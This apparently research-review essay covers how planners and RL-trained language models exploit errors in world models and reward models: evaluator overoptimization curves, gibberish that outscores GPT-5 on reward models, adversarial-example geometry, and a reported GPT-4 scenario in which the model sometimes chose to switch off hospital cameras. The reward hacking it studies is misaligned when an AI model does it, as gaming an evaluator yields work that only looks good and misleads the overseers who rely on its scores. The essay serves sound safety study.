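The earlier evaluator overrates one plan in a million by 20 points, for an average error of 0.00002. A planner that draws 100 plans at random has a 0.01% chance of drawing the overrated one, and the average error on its choices is at most 0.002 points. The evaluator is nearly perfect for this planner and needs no defense against an attacker. With a million draws, the limit on the average error rises to 20 points, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

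A low average error can still allow a disaster. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of choosing a catastrophic plan at each decision, it has about a 63% chance of choosing at least one over 10,000 independent decisions. Average accuracy is enough only when mistakes are tolerable or very rare over the system's whole life.

The planner's choices also change which plans matter. The cross-entropy method moves towards high-scoring plans in every round, and reinforcement learning does so over a whole training run, so K can become enormous. Developers therefore have to check the evaluator on the plans the system returns now, because it may not be as accurate on these as it was on last month's. This is a distribution shift, as sceptics say, but selection by score favours overestimates, whereas a change of weather or users can push the evaluator's errors in either direction.

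*and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, contains a further objection. The pessimist says that a trained function will have strange errors on inputs that look typical to the AI but not to people, and that these errors become deadly when a powerful system optimizes over them. If so, an agent that avoids unfamiliar plans will still run into some of these errors, because the plans that lead to them will look familiar to it. The pessimist gives no evidence for this, but if true, it would undermine the hope that staying close to past experience keeps a planner safe.

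Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world people would find almost worthless, and he doesn't claim that average accuracy holds up under unlimited search. He wants to avoid giving AI systems such values at all, and to build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. Even then, he says, relying on strange motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

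### Who the adversary is

Computer security is hard partly because attackers adapt. Pope points out that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't decay like this, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Chatbots don't usually attack themselves either. In 2023, users were tricking ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but the model didn't steer ordinary conversations towards such tricks.

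Pope thinks what matters is whether a system moves towards or away from inputs that would corrupt its values. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly, and people try to avoid both. He also gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a hypothetical hospital scenario to test how it would handle adversarial inputs. In about 20% of its answers, the model said it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it chose to switch them off about half the time and almost always said it would alert staff. Pope had adjusted the prompt to get usable answers, and the answers show only what the model said it would do.

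Pope's point about the 99% figure applies more clearly to the training process than to a planner. If developers correct an exploit and run the planner again, it returns the plan that now scores highest, which may be another exploit. The planner responds to the defence much as an attacker would. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be a real adversary, and he thinks developers should concentrate on not creating one.

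### Questions of fact that divide the two views

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about particular systems:

- How often do exploits turn up among the plans an agent considers? Sceptics expect almost none if the agent drafts plans from what worked before. Their opponents expect an intelligent agent to think of them about as easily as it thinks of good new plans.
- Does training on an evaluator's scores teach the action network about the evaluator's errors? The blue-paint case could be tried directly, by giving an evaluator a known bias and watching what the agent does when it gets a new way to exploit it.
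- How much selection does a useful agent need? The best of 100 sensible drafts may be good enough for many tasks. If developers need plans far better than the drafts, they will have to search harder or train on the score.
- Do new exploits appear in deployment faster than people can correct the evaluator? This depends on how different the new surroundings are, and on whether anyone can judge the results there.
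- Can an agent tell when its own evaluator is about to mislead it? Turner expects reflective agents to avoid such situations. DaemonicSigil thinks they will miss the cases where the wrong outcome is, by the agent's own standard, exactly what it wanted.

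## Whether searching longer finds worse plans

If a planner attacks its own evaluator, searching longer should raise the predicted score of the chosen plan and lower its true value. A fall in true value means that the search replaced a better plan with a worse one. A plateau isn't enough evidence of an attack, because any search stops improving once it runs out of better plans.

In a preprint, Tian and colleagues tested whether searching longer finds worse plans. They ran the cross-entropy method for 30 iterations on world models that other researchers had released. After each iteration, they executed the current plan in a simulator, always from the same starting state, so each result shows how the plan would have performed if the search had stopped there.

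The clearest decline came on a task called Wall, where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. With a world model called DINO-WM, the share of the 148 problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so the plans were getting better by the model's own measure. In one example, the plan reached the goal after 10 iterations, but after 30 it left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

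The decline was much smaller on two tasks with another world model, LeWM. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Across the three tasks, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 even though success fell, so most of the predicted improvement was not real.

More search didn't always find worse plans. Tripling the number of candidates per iteration gave 0.45 on Wall instead of 0.39, not a significant change. Extra iterations did more damage, perhaps because they move the distribution towards whatever scored well last time, while extra candidates sample the same distribution more densely.

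Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from the same iteration on Wall, to compare differences in predicted cost with differences in true cost. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

### The adversarial rate

Average success can hide losses, because a search may solve one problem while it loses another. Tian and colleagues therefore define a planner's adversarial rate:

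adversarial rate = (problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails) / (problems solved at some iteration)

On Wall, the planner produced a successful plan in at least one iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%).

One weakness of this measure is that it counts a solution at any of 30 iterations, so a plan that briefly succeeds by luck and then drifts away is recorded as a loss. But in every case where the failing plan could be compared with the earlier plan that worked (61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube), the failing plan had a lower predicted cost, so the planner had moved to a plan that the model wrongly rated as better.

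Tian and colleagues measured the rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some combinations used a second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages its sampled action sequences, weighting those with a low predicted cost more heavily.

| Task and world model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
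| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
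| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. With DINO-WM, the same cross-entropy planner lost half of its solutions on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze. Selecting plans by score for 30 iterations therefore produces bad plans only if the world model has an error on that task that the search can reach.

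### Why the model's predictions don't reveal the failures

Rejecting plans whose predicted future looks wrong is a poor safeguard, because the planner searches for plans whose predicted future looks like the goal. The prediction will therefore tend to look right whether or not the plan works.

Tian and colleagues measured how well various scores separate the two, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other scores for detecting unusual inputs got 0.56 and 0.63. The model was predicting realistic final states that didn't occur.

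Looking at the actions helped slightly on Wall, where some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. The share of such actions in a plan scored 0.63. Limiting every action to the training range cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions had been outside the range. The failing plans on Cube mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

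### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to cause the predicted future, so one can check whether those actions are consistent with that future.

The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues does this with a small second network, trained on real experience to estimate the actions between two consecutive states. During planning, the network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty for any mismatch with the planned actions. Suppose the planned moves total 10 units, but the predicted states show the kind of change that moves totaling 4 usually cause. The prediction is probably wrong, and the planner penalizes the plan for the mismatch.

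The check compares sums of actions because these world models predict only one state for every five actions. Many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place, so the individual actions can't be recovered from the states before and after. On TwoRoom, a network estimated the sum almost perfectly but did no better on the individual actions than guessing their average.

If ĉ is the predicted cost, r the mismatch and λ (lambda) the weight of the penalty, the planner chooses a working plan g over a failing plan b when

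λ · ( r(b) − r(g) ) > ĉ(g) − ĉ(b)

The right-hand side is the amount by which the model wrongly favours the failing plan. The check only has to penalize failing plans by more than that amount; it doesn't have to identify them reliably.

On Wall, the check raised final success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. On Cube, it raised success from 0.64 to 0.79. The largest gain was for MPPI with the JEPA-WM world model on Wall, where success rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The check added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time. Stopping early was less effective, since the cross-entropy planner did not exceed 0.56 on Wall at any iteration. The check gave no significant gain on the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and for JEPA-WM on PushT, success was lower with the check (0.52) than without it (0.67).

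When Tian and colleagues doubled the iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. That is still far better than 0.28 without the check, but the drop suggests that a longer search starts to find plans that pass the check and fail anyway. The problem may therefore be harder to fix than a critic of the planner-as-attacker view might think.

### What replanning recovers

Robots often execute part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which gives them a chance to recover from a bad plan. The standard replanning procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline begins. Under that procedure, the cross-entropy planner solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% after its second. The round-trip check raised the first figure to 66% but barely changed the second, which was 89%.

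Replanning recovered less on the other tasks. On Cube, it raised success from 0.64 to 0.70, and adding the check brought it to 0.81. On TwoRoom, replanning raised success from 0.77 to 0.85. Most benchmarks for these world models report only success with replanning, so a planner can score well even if many of its searches end in bad plans. Those bad plans matter much more when the robot's first mistake is irreversible than when it can try again.

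### Wrong labels in the training data

The failures on Wall came from a mismatch in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures, but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual test missed the problem.

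Tian and colleagues corrected the labels on the positions and trained the model further. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. On a set of 50 problems, further training reached a success rate of 0.84 with the corrected labels but only 0.42 with the uncorrected ones, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

This counts against reading the Wall result as a close relative of adversarial images. Image classifiers have adversarial examples even when their training labels are correct, whereas on Wall the planner exploited a mistake in a dataset, and fixing the mistake removed most of the problem. Still, the search found the mistake without being designed to. Tian and colleagues also did not trace the failures on Cube and Reacher to bad labels, and those combinations lost between 16% and 47% of their solutions.

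The error is also in the world model, not in a model of human values. The same formula measures how far the predicted ending and the real ending are from the goal picture, so any gap between the two distances comes entirely from a wrong prediction of what the actions will do. An agent that correctly predicts it will make imitation diamonds, but rates them as real ones, has a different problem. The round-trip check would not help with that problem, because the actions and the predicted future would match.

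### Earlier cases and stronger optimizers

Researchers had seen planners and policies exploit world models before. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting and sometimes put out fireballs that had begun to form. These movements did not work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a case where the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

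Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation harder to exploit by adding randomness, which they controlled with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller scored 2,086 in the imitation and 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 for random play. At 1.15, it scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

The gap between 2,086 and 193 is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At that temperature the imitation monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so nearly any controller would have scored high without searching for a flaw. The experiment also varied the model's randomness rather than the length of the search.

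Boney, Di Palo and colleagues came closer to this question in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). They called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model" (its world model) and argued that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. In one example, the planner controlled a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. It chose a setting for each valve at 300 points in time, 900 numbers in all, using 10,000 steps of an optimizer that follows the model's gradient. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly and broke the pressure limit, and the reactor behaved quite differently from the model's prediction. The model had been trained on about half a million steps of operation, so the failure was not due to a tiny dataset.

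In Boney and colleagues' experiments, the type of search mattered on the harder tasks. On Cartpole, where the planner controls one number at a time, neither gradient-based planning nor the cross-entropy method exploited the model. On Half-cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints, gradient-based planning failed completely, while the cross-entropy method earned an average return of 10,955. When they penalized plans that looked unfamiliar, the two methods earned 12,796 and 12,967. But the penalty also discouraged the agent from trying new things, and in the most complex tasks learning stalled after about ten episodes.

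Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found the same difference between optimizers with DINO-WM on PointMaze. With gradient-based planning, the gap between the model's predicted distance to the goal and the real distance grew as the search went on, though adversarial training of the world model narrowed it. With the cross-entropy method there was almost no gap, which fits the table above, where that method lost none of its 50 solutions on PointMaze. But the cross-entropy method is not safe in general, since with the same world model it lost half of its solutions on Wall.

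A gradient-based planner follows the model's gradient, as a white-box attacker does, so it unsurprisingly tends to exploit errors sooner than a planner that only compares samples.

### The same curve for reward models

In all of these cases the reward or goal was known and the world model was wrong. Language models trained on human preferences don't need to predict a physical future, but their reward model can be wrong about what people prefer.

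Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

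They measured search pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gain R in the gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The first term is the early gain, and β determines how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gain turned into a loss.

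The best place to stop is where the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, that is d = α/(2β), and the score is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score is back at its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion. Best-of-n can therefore be past its peak and still do much better than no search. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because it can keep moving the policy for as long as training continues.

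Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system is a better attacker, though they tried only those two sizes. They didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

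KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to get the same gain or damage. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. A KL penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much like stopping training sooner, although the researchers noted that this could depend on their settings.

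### What later work confirmed and revised

The basic finding has held up in newer systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The problem therefore occurs even without a separate evaluator. Of the three reward models compared in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard one gave the highest scores to the answers it picked from up to 405 candidates, but its picks got the lowest gold scores.

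The larger revision concerns how far it is safe to search. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ (sigma), and prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

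σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching harder can help while K is below the logarithm, but once K exceeds it, the data can't support further gains. Ten times as much data raises the useful K by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates.

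Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best number of candidates, up to 8,192, and recorded the gold score at that number. These peak scores closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only about 40%. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

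The proof also shows that a longer search does no harm if the evaluator scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the preference data. The answers a policy picks then have, on average, exactly the gold reward the evaluator assigns them, however hard the policy searches. The gain levels off but never turns into a loss. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires an evaluator worse than this ideal, such as one that gives confident high scores to answers about which the data contain almost no information. Aouad and colleagues prove this only for their simplified model, but it explains why a planner with a limited evaluator need not end up worse off.

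Choosing an evaluator by its test accuracy can lead developers to one that holds up less well under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, and others answered straight away. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the judges that answered straight away reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

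In one run, training had raised a reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from this judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy that learned from the untrained version of the judge was rated 542 at that step. The corresponding policy for a trained judge that answered straight away peaked at 961.

These rankings depend on the gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of held-out pairs. Like the judges that did best, it answers without reasoning, so it may share some of their errors. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also changed the training method along with the answer format, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the written reasoning itself caused the worse results.

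## Whether exploits lie outside the training data

The overrated options that a long search finds may be very different from the evaluator's training data or similar to it. Developers need to know which kind a planner is exploiting, because more of the same data helps with similar options but may not help with very different ones.

Researchers usually draw this distinction with the data manifold. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 3,072 numbers, and picking them at random will almost certainly produce static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as changes in lighting, background or the angle of an object. The images that such changes can produce form the manifold, a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives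 a rough idea of how thin it is. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of this size, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation and 216 for 95%.

An evaluator can score points on the data manifold accurately and points just off it badly, because training and the usual tests cover only the manifold. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) stress that many directions lead off a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space, and an attacker can use any of them to leave the data.

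### A variable the data never use

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose a plan for baking bread has an oven setting x and an amount y of some additive, and no batch in the training data contained the additive. The true value of a plan and the score that an evaluator has learned are:

true value = −(x − 1)² − y²

learned score = −(x − 1)² + 0.5y

The two formulas agree exactly whenever y is 0, so the evaluator makes no errors on its training data or on any test set collected the same way. If the planner can set y anywhere from 0 to 10, it picks x = 1 and y = 10, a plan that the evaluator scores at +5 but whose true value is −100. Restricted to y = 0, the planner picks x = 1, which is the best possible plan.

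Another million batches without the additive would not help determine its coefficient, because any value fits them as well as 0.5 does. With a coefficient of −0.5, the planner would have correctly left the additive out, but only by luck. Such luck quickly becomes less likely as the number of unused variables grows. If each of 20 harmful additives independently has an even chance of a positive coefficient, the chance that the planner avoids them all is about one in a million.

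Compare an evaluator that ignores the additive but puts the best oven setting slightly too high:

learned score = −(x − 1.3)²

With y held at 0, the planner picks x = 1.3 and gets a true value of −0.09. This on-manifold error is small because batches baked near that setting limit the score's error. Additional ordinary batches would move the score's peak towards x = 1.

Melamed and colleagues prove that something like the stray 0.5 appears in two-layer neural networks when the training data lie on a flat surface inside a larger space. Each update to a neuron's weights in these networks is a multiple of a training input. If an input variable is always 0 in the training data, its weight therefore keeps the random value it had before training.

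These leftover weights make the network's output steep in the directions the data don't use. If d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ of them unused, and k of the network's m neurons are active at a given point, then with high probability the slope in the unused directions is at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions unused, that is about 0.47. On an input with thousands of dimensions, a fairly small step can change the answer, and the same step works on many different inputs. The proof that such a step exists requires far more unused dimensions than neurons, which is unrealistic for large networks. It also assumes that the data lie on a perfectly flat surface, which real data don't. But the mechanism doesn't depend on bad labels or too few examples.

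These networks become more robust if they start from smaller weights or if training penalizes large weights. In the bakery, the penalty would shrink the 0.5 weight towards 0. The planner would then have no reason to use the additive, but the evaluator still wouldn't lower the score for using it. If the additive saved money and the score counted money, the planner would use it again.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

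If every adversarial example lay off the manifold, developers could concentrate on keeping planners near the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this premise with a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so every image came from a known letter, a known font and a few numbers describing the transformation.

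Stutz and colleagues then attacked classifiers in two ways. The usual attack changed pixels directly and moved images off the manifold almost at right angles, since the nearest true letter image they could find was nearly always the original. The on-manifold attack changed only the transformation numbers, by limited amounts, and the program redrew the letter. An A stayed an A in the same font, perhaps tilted or stretched a little more, but the classifier misread some of these images too. These on-manifold errors were harder to find than the usual adversarial examples.

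Stutz and colleagues call the on-manifold examples ordinary generalization errors. The program could have drawn any of these images by chance, so each one belongs to the region that a normal test set samples. If this is right, more training data should reduce these errors. As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the usual attack succeeded about as often as before. The two kinds of error in the bakery behave the same way, since more batches correct the error in the oven setting but not the one involving the additive.

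The results on real images are less clear, because nobody knows the exact manifold of handwriting or faces. Stutz and colleagues approximated it by training a separate image generator for each class, so that an altered 5 would still be a 5. On handwritten characters, the on-manifold attack made sensible changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. On photographs of faces, most of its images weren't very realistic, so some of them probably lay off the true manifold.

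### Errors that twenty million tests missed

Even if on-manifold examples are ordinary errors, they can persist after training on an enormous amount of data, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) show in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but on-manifold errors still existed.

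An attack that moved only along the spheres still found errors. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Nearly every point was close to an error, even though errors were so rare that random testing never found one.

This is possible because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, the patch they cover has to reach nearly to the equator to make up even a tiny share of the surface. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

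z / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds as often as the model errs. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.3 and the distance is about 0.10. With an error rate of one in ten million, z is 5.2 and the distance is about 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times as accurate barely more than doubles the distance to its nearest error.

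A simpler network that suited the task better did reach a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the 500 coefficients that defined its boundary were wrong. The errors in these coefficients averaged out on typical points, though a search could find points where they didn't.

Restricting a planner to ordinary-looking plans therefore doesn't guarantee safety, at least if those plans can vary in hundreds of independent ways. On spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors. The estimates for photographs suggest that a single class of image may vary in far fewer than 100 independent ways, so the spheres may exaggerate the on-manifold danger for images. Nobody has comparable estimates for plans in general.

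Gilmer and colleagues also found that their theorem doesn't explain the errors of real image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the nearest errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, so the geometry of the data would allow the network's errors to be about five times as far away as they are. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise cites a proof that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class occupies a sufficiently small region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't by itself explain the adversarial examples people find in practice.

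### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the nearby errors by how training shapes the boundary between two classes. We can picture all real photographs as lying on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a box, with pictures of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. They argue that training lays the boundary almost flat along the sheet, instead of raising the vertical walls one might expect between the cats and the guacamole. Training then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below each cat and just above each bowl of guacamole.

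This arrangement is easier to learn because the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, so gentle dimples are enough to separate neighbouring pictures. It also puts every cat picture just above a vast region that the classifier labels guacamole, so an attacker only has to move the picture down through the boundary. The change looks like noise because it points away from the sheet, and no real pictures of guacamole lie in that direction.

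To test the idea on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with a network that compresses an image and then restores it. Attacks confined to this surface had to change images 3.6 times as much as unrestricted attacks on MNIST, 6.2 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as much on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Attacks that had to move away from the surface needed only 1% to 3% more change than unrestricted ones.

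These figures may understate the gap. Some of the on-manifold changes visibly turned an aeroplane into a bird, with new colours and shorter wings. If the picture really has become more like a bird, the classifier's new label is correct and the attack hasn't found an error. Stutz and colleagues guarded against this by using a separate generator for each class.

The claim that networks are especially steep away from the manifold has weaker support. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a random change is nearly perpendicular to a thin surface. Shamir and colleagues found that attacks on MNIST and ImageNet moved along the surface somewhat more than random changes would have, and attacks on CIFAR-10 only slightly less. The simplest explanation is that most attacks leave the manifold because most directions do, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue. The dimpled picture also doesn't explain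 why the same adversarial image often fools several different networks.

Newer systems show a similar pattern. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that attacks push its internal representations of images in directions that normal images rarely use. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied how large a region of images a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and followed the network's gradient until the network was more than 90% confident, which is close to what a gradient-based planner does when it can choose any image. By one common measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one class varied in about 10. A second measure gave at least 500 dimensions for the generated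 images and about 20 for the photographs.

In CLIP, the region of image space that matched a string of random letters was about as high-dimensional as the region that matched "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions withstood attacks better, although this correlation doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks accepted far more than natural images, so a search has a lot of room to move away from real photographs if nothing keeps it near them.

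### Gibberish that reward models prefer

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by an invisible amount. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models also give high scores to text far from anything a person would write. Their main target, built on the open language model Llama, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

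They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. They scrambled the language model's tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in a fixed way before passing them to the reward model, so that it received meaningless text. They also dropped the usual KL penalty. The training used only the scores, without access to the reward model's weights. They tried two ways of scrambling and repeated the experiment on a reward model based on Qwen, another open language model. They compared the results with answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and with random tokens.

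| Average score | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish after training, with the vocabulary shuffled at random | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Gibberish after training, with another model's token numbering | +33.64 | +16.86 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 test answers scored higher than GPT-5's on the Llama-based model. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the test answer was a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

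The random-token results rule out the simplest explanation, that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. Random text is about as far from normal answers as text can be, yet on the Llama-based model none of it beat GPT-5. The scrambled answers did even worse before training, averaging −18.15. Most of the unfamiliar region scores badly, so a search has to find the parts that score well, unlike in the bakery, where every extra gram of additive raised the score.

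Those parts can be specific. In one test on the Llama-based model, Zhang and colleagues truncated the winning gibberish. The first 1,792 tokens scored about +7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, while all 2,048 scored over +30. A planner that drew random text and kept the best of a few hundred samples would probably have found nothing. Reinforcement learning succeeded because it used the scores of its earlier attempts to choose where to search next.

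The experiment still differs considerably from ordinary training. The scrambling removed every good answer from the search, so the policy could only find gibberish that scored higher or lower. A normal policy starts from readable answers and can raise its score by improving them. The outcome would also depend heavily on the KL penalty. The gibberish scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. With β at 0.05, a penalty on the whole answer cancels that advantage once the KL divergence exceeds about 526. Over 2,048 tokens, that means each token is on average only 1.3 times as likely under the new policy as under the starting one, which gibberish would easily exceed. With β at 0.001, the limit rises to a factor of several hundred thousand per token, and the penalty might no longer prevent the policy from shifting to gibberish.

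### Which exploits more ordinary data would remove

More of the usual training data should remove errors like the misplaced oven setting, where correctly labeled examples surround the mistake. Stutz and colleagues observed this directly. Progress may be slow when ordinary cases vary in very many ways, because the remaining errors become too rare to appear in new data, but a search can still find them.

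More ordinary data would do little to correct the scores of the additive or the gibberish, because people who compare answers to a question about dogs never see pages of scrambled programming terms. To correct these scores, developers need labelled examples from outside the usual range, or a training method that gives unfamiliar options low scores by default. They can also restrict the planner, for instance to options drafted by a generator trained on normal ones.

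More ordinary data doesn't help if its labels are wrong. On Tian and colleagues' Wall task, for example, correcting the labels removed most of the problem. Reward models that overrate long or confident answers may have a similar problem, if the people who labelled the data overrated them too.

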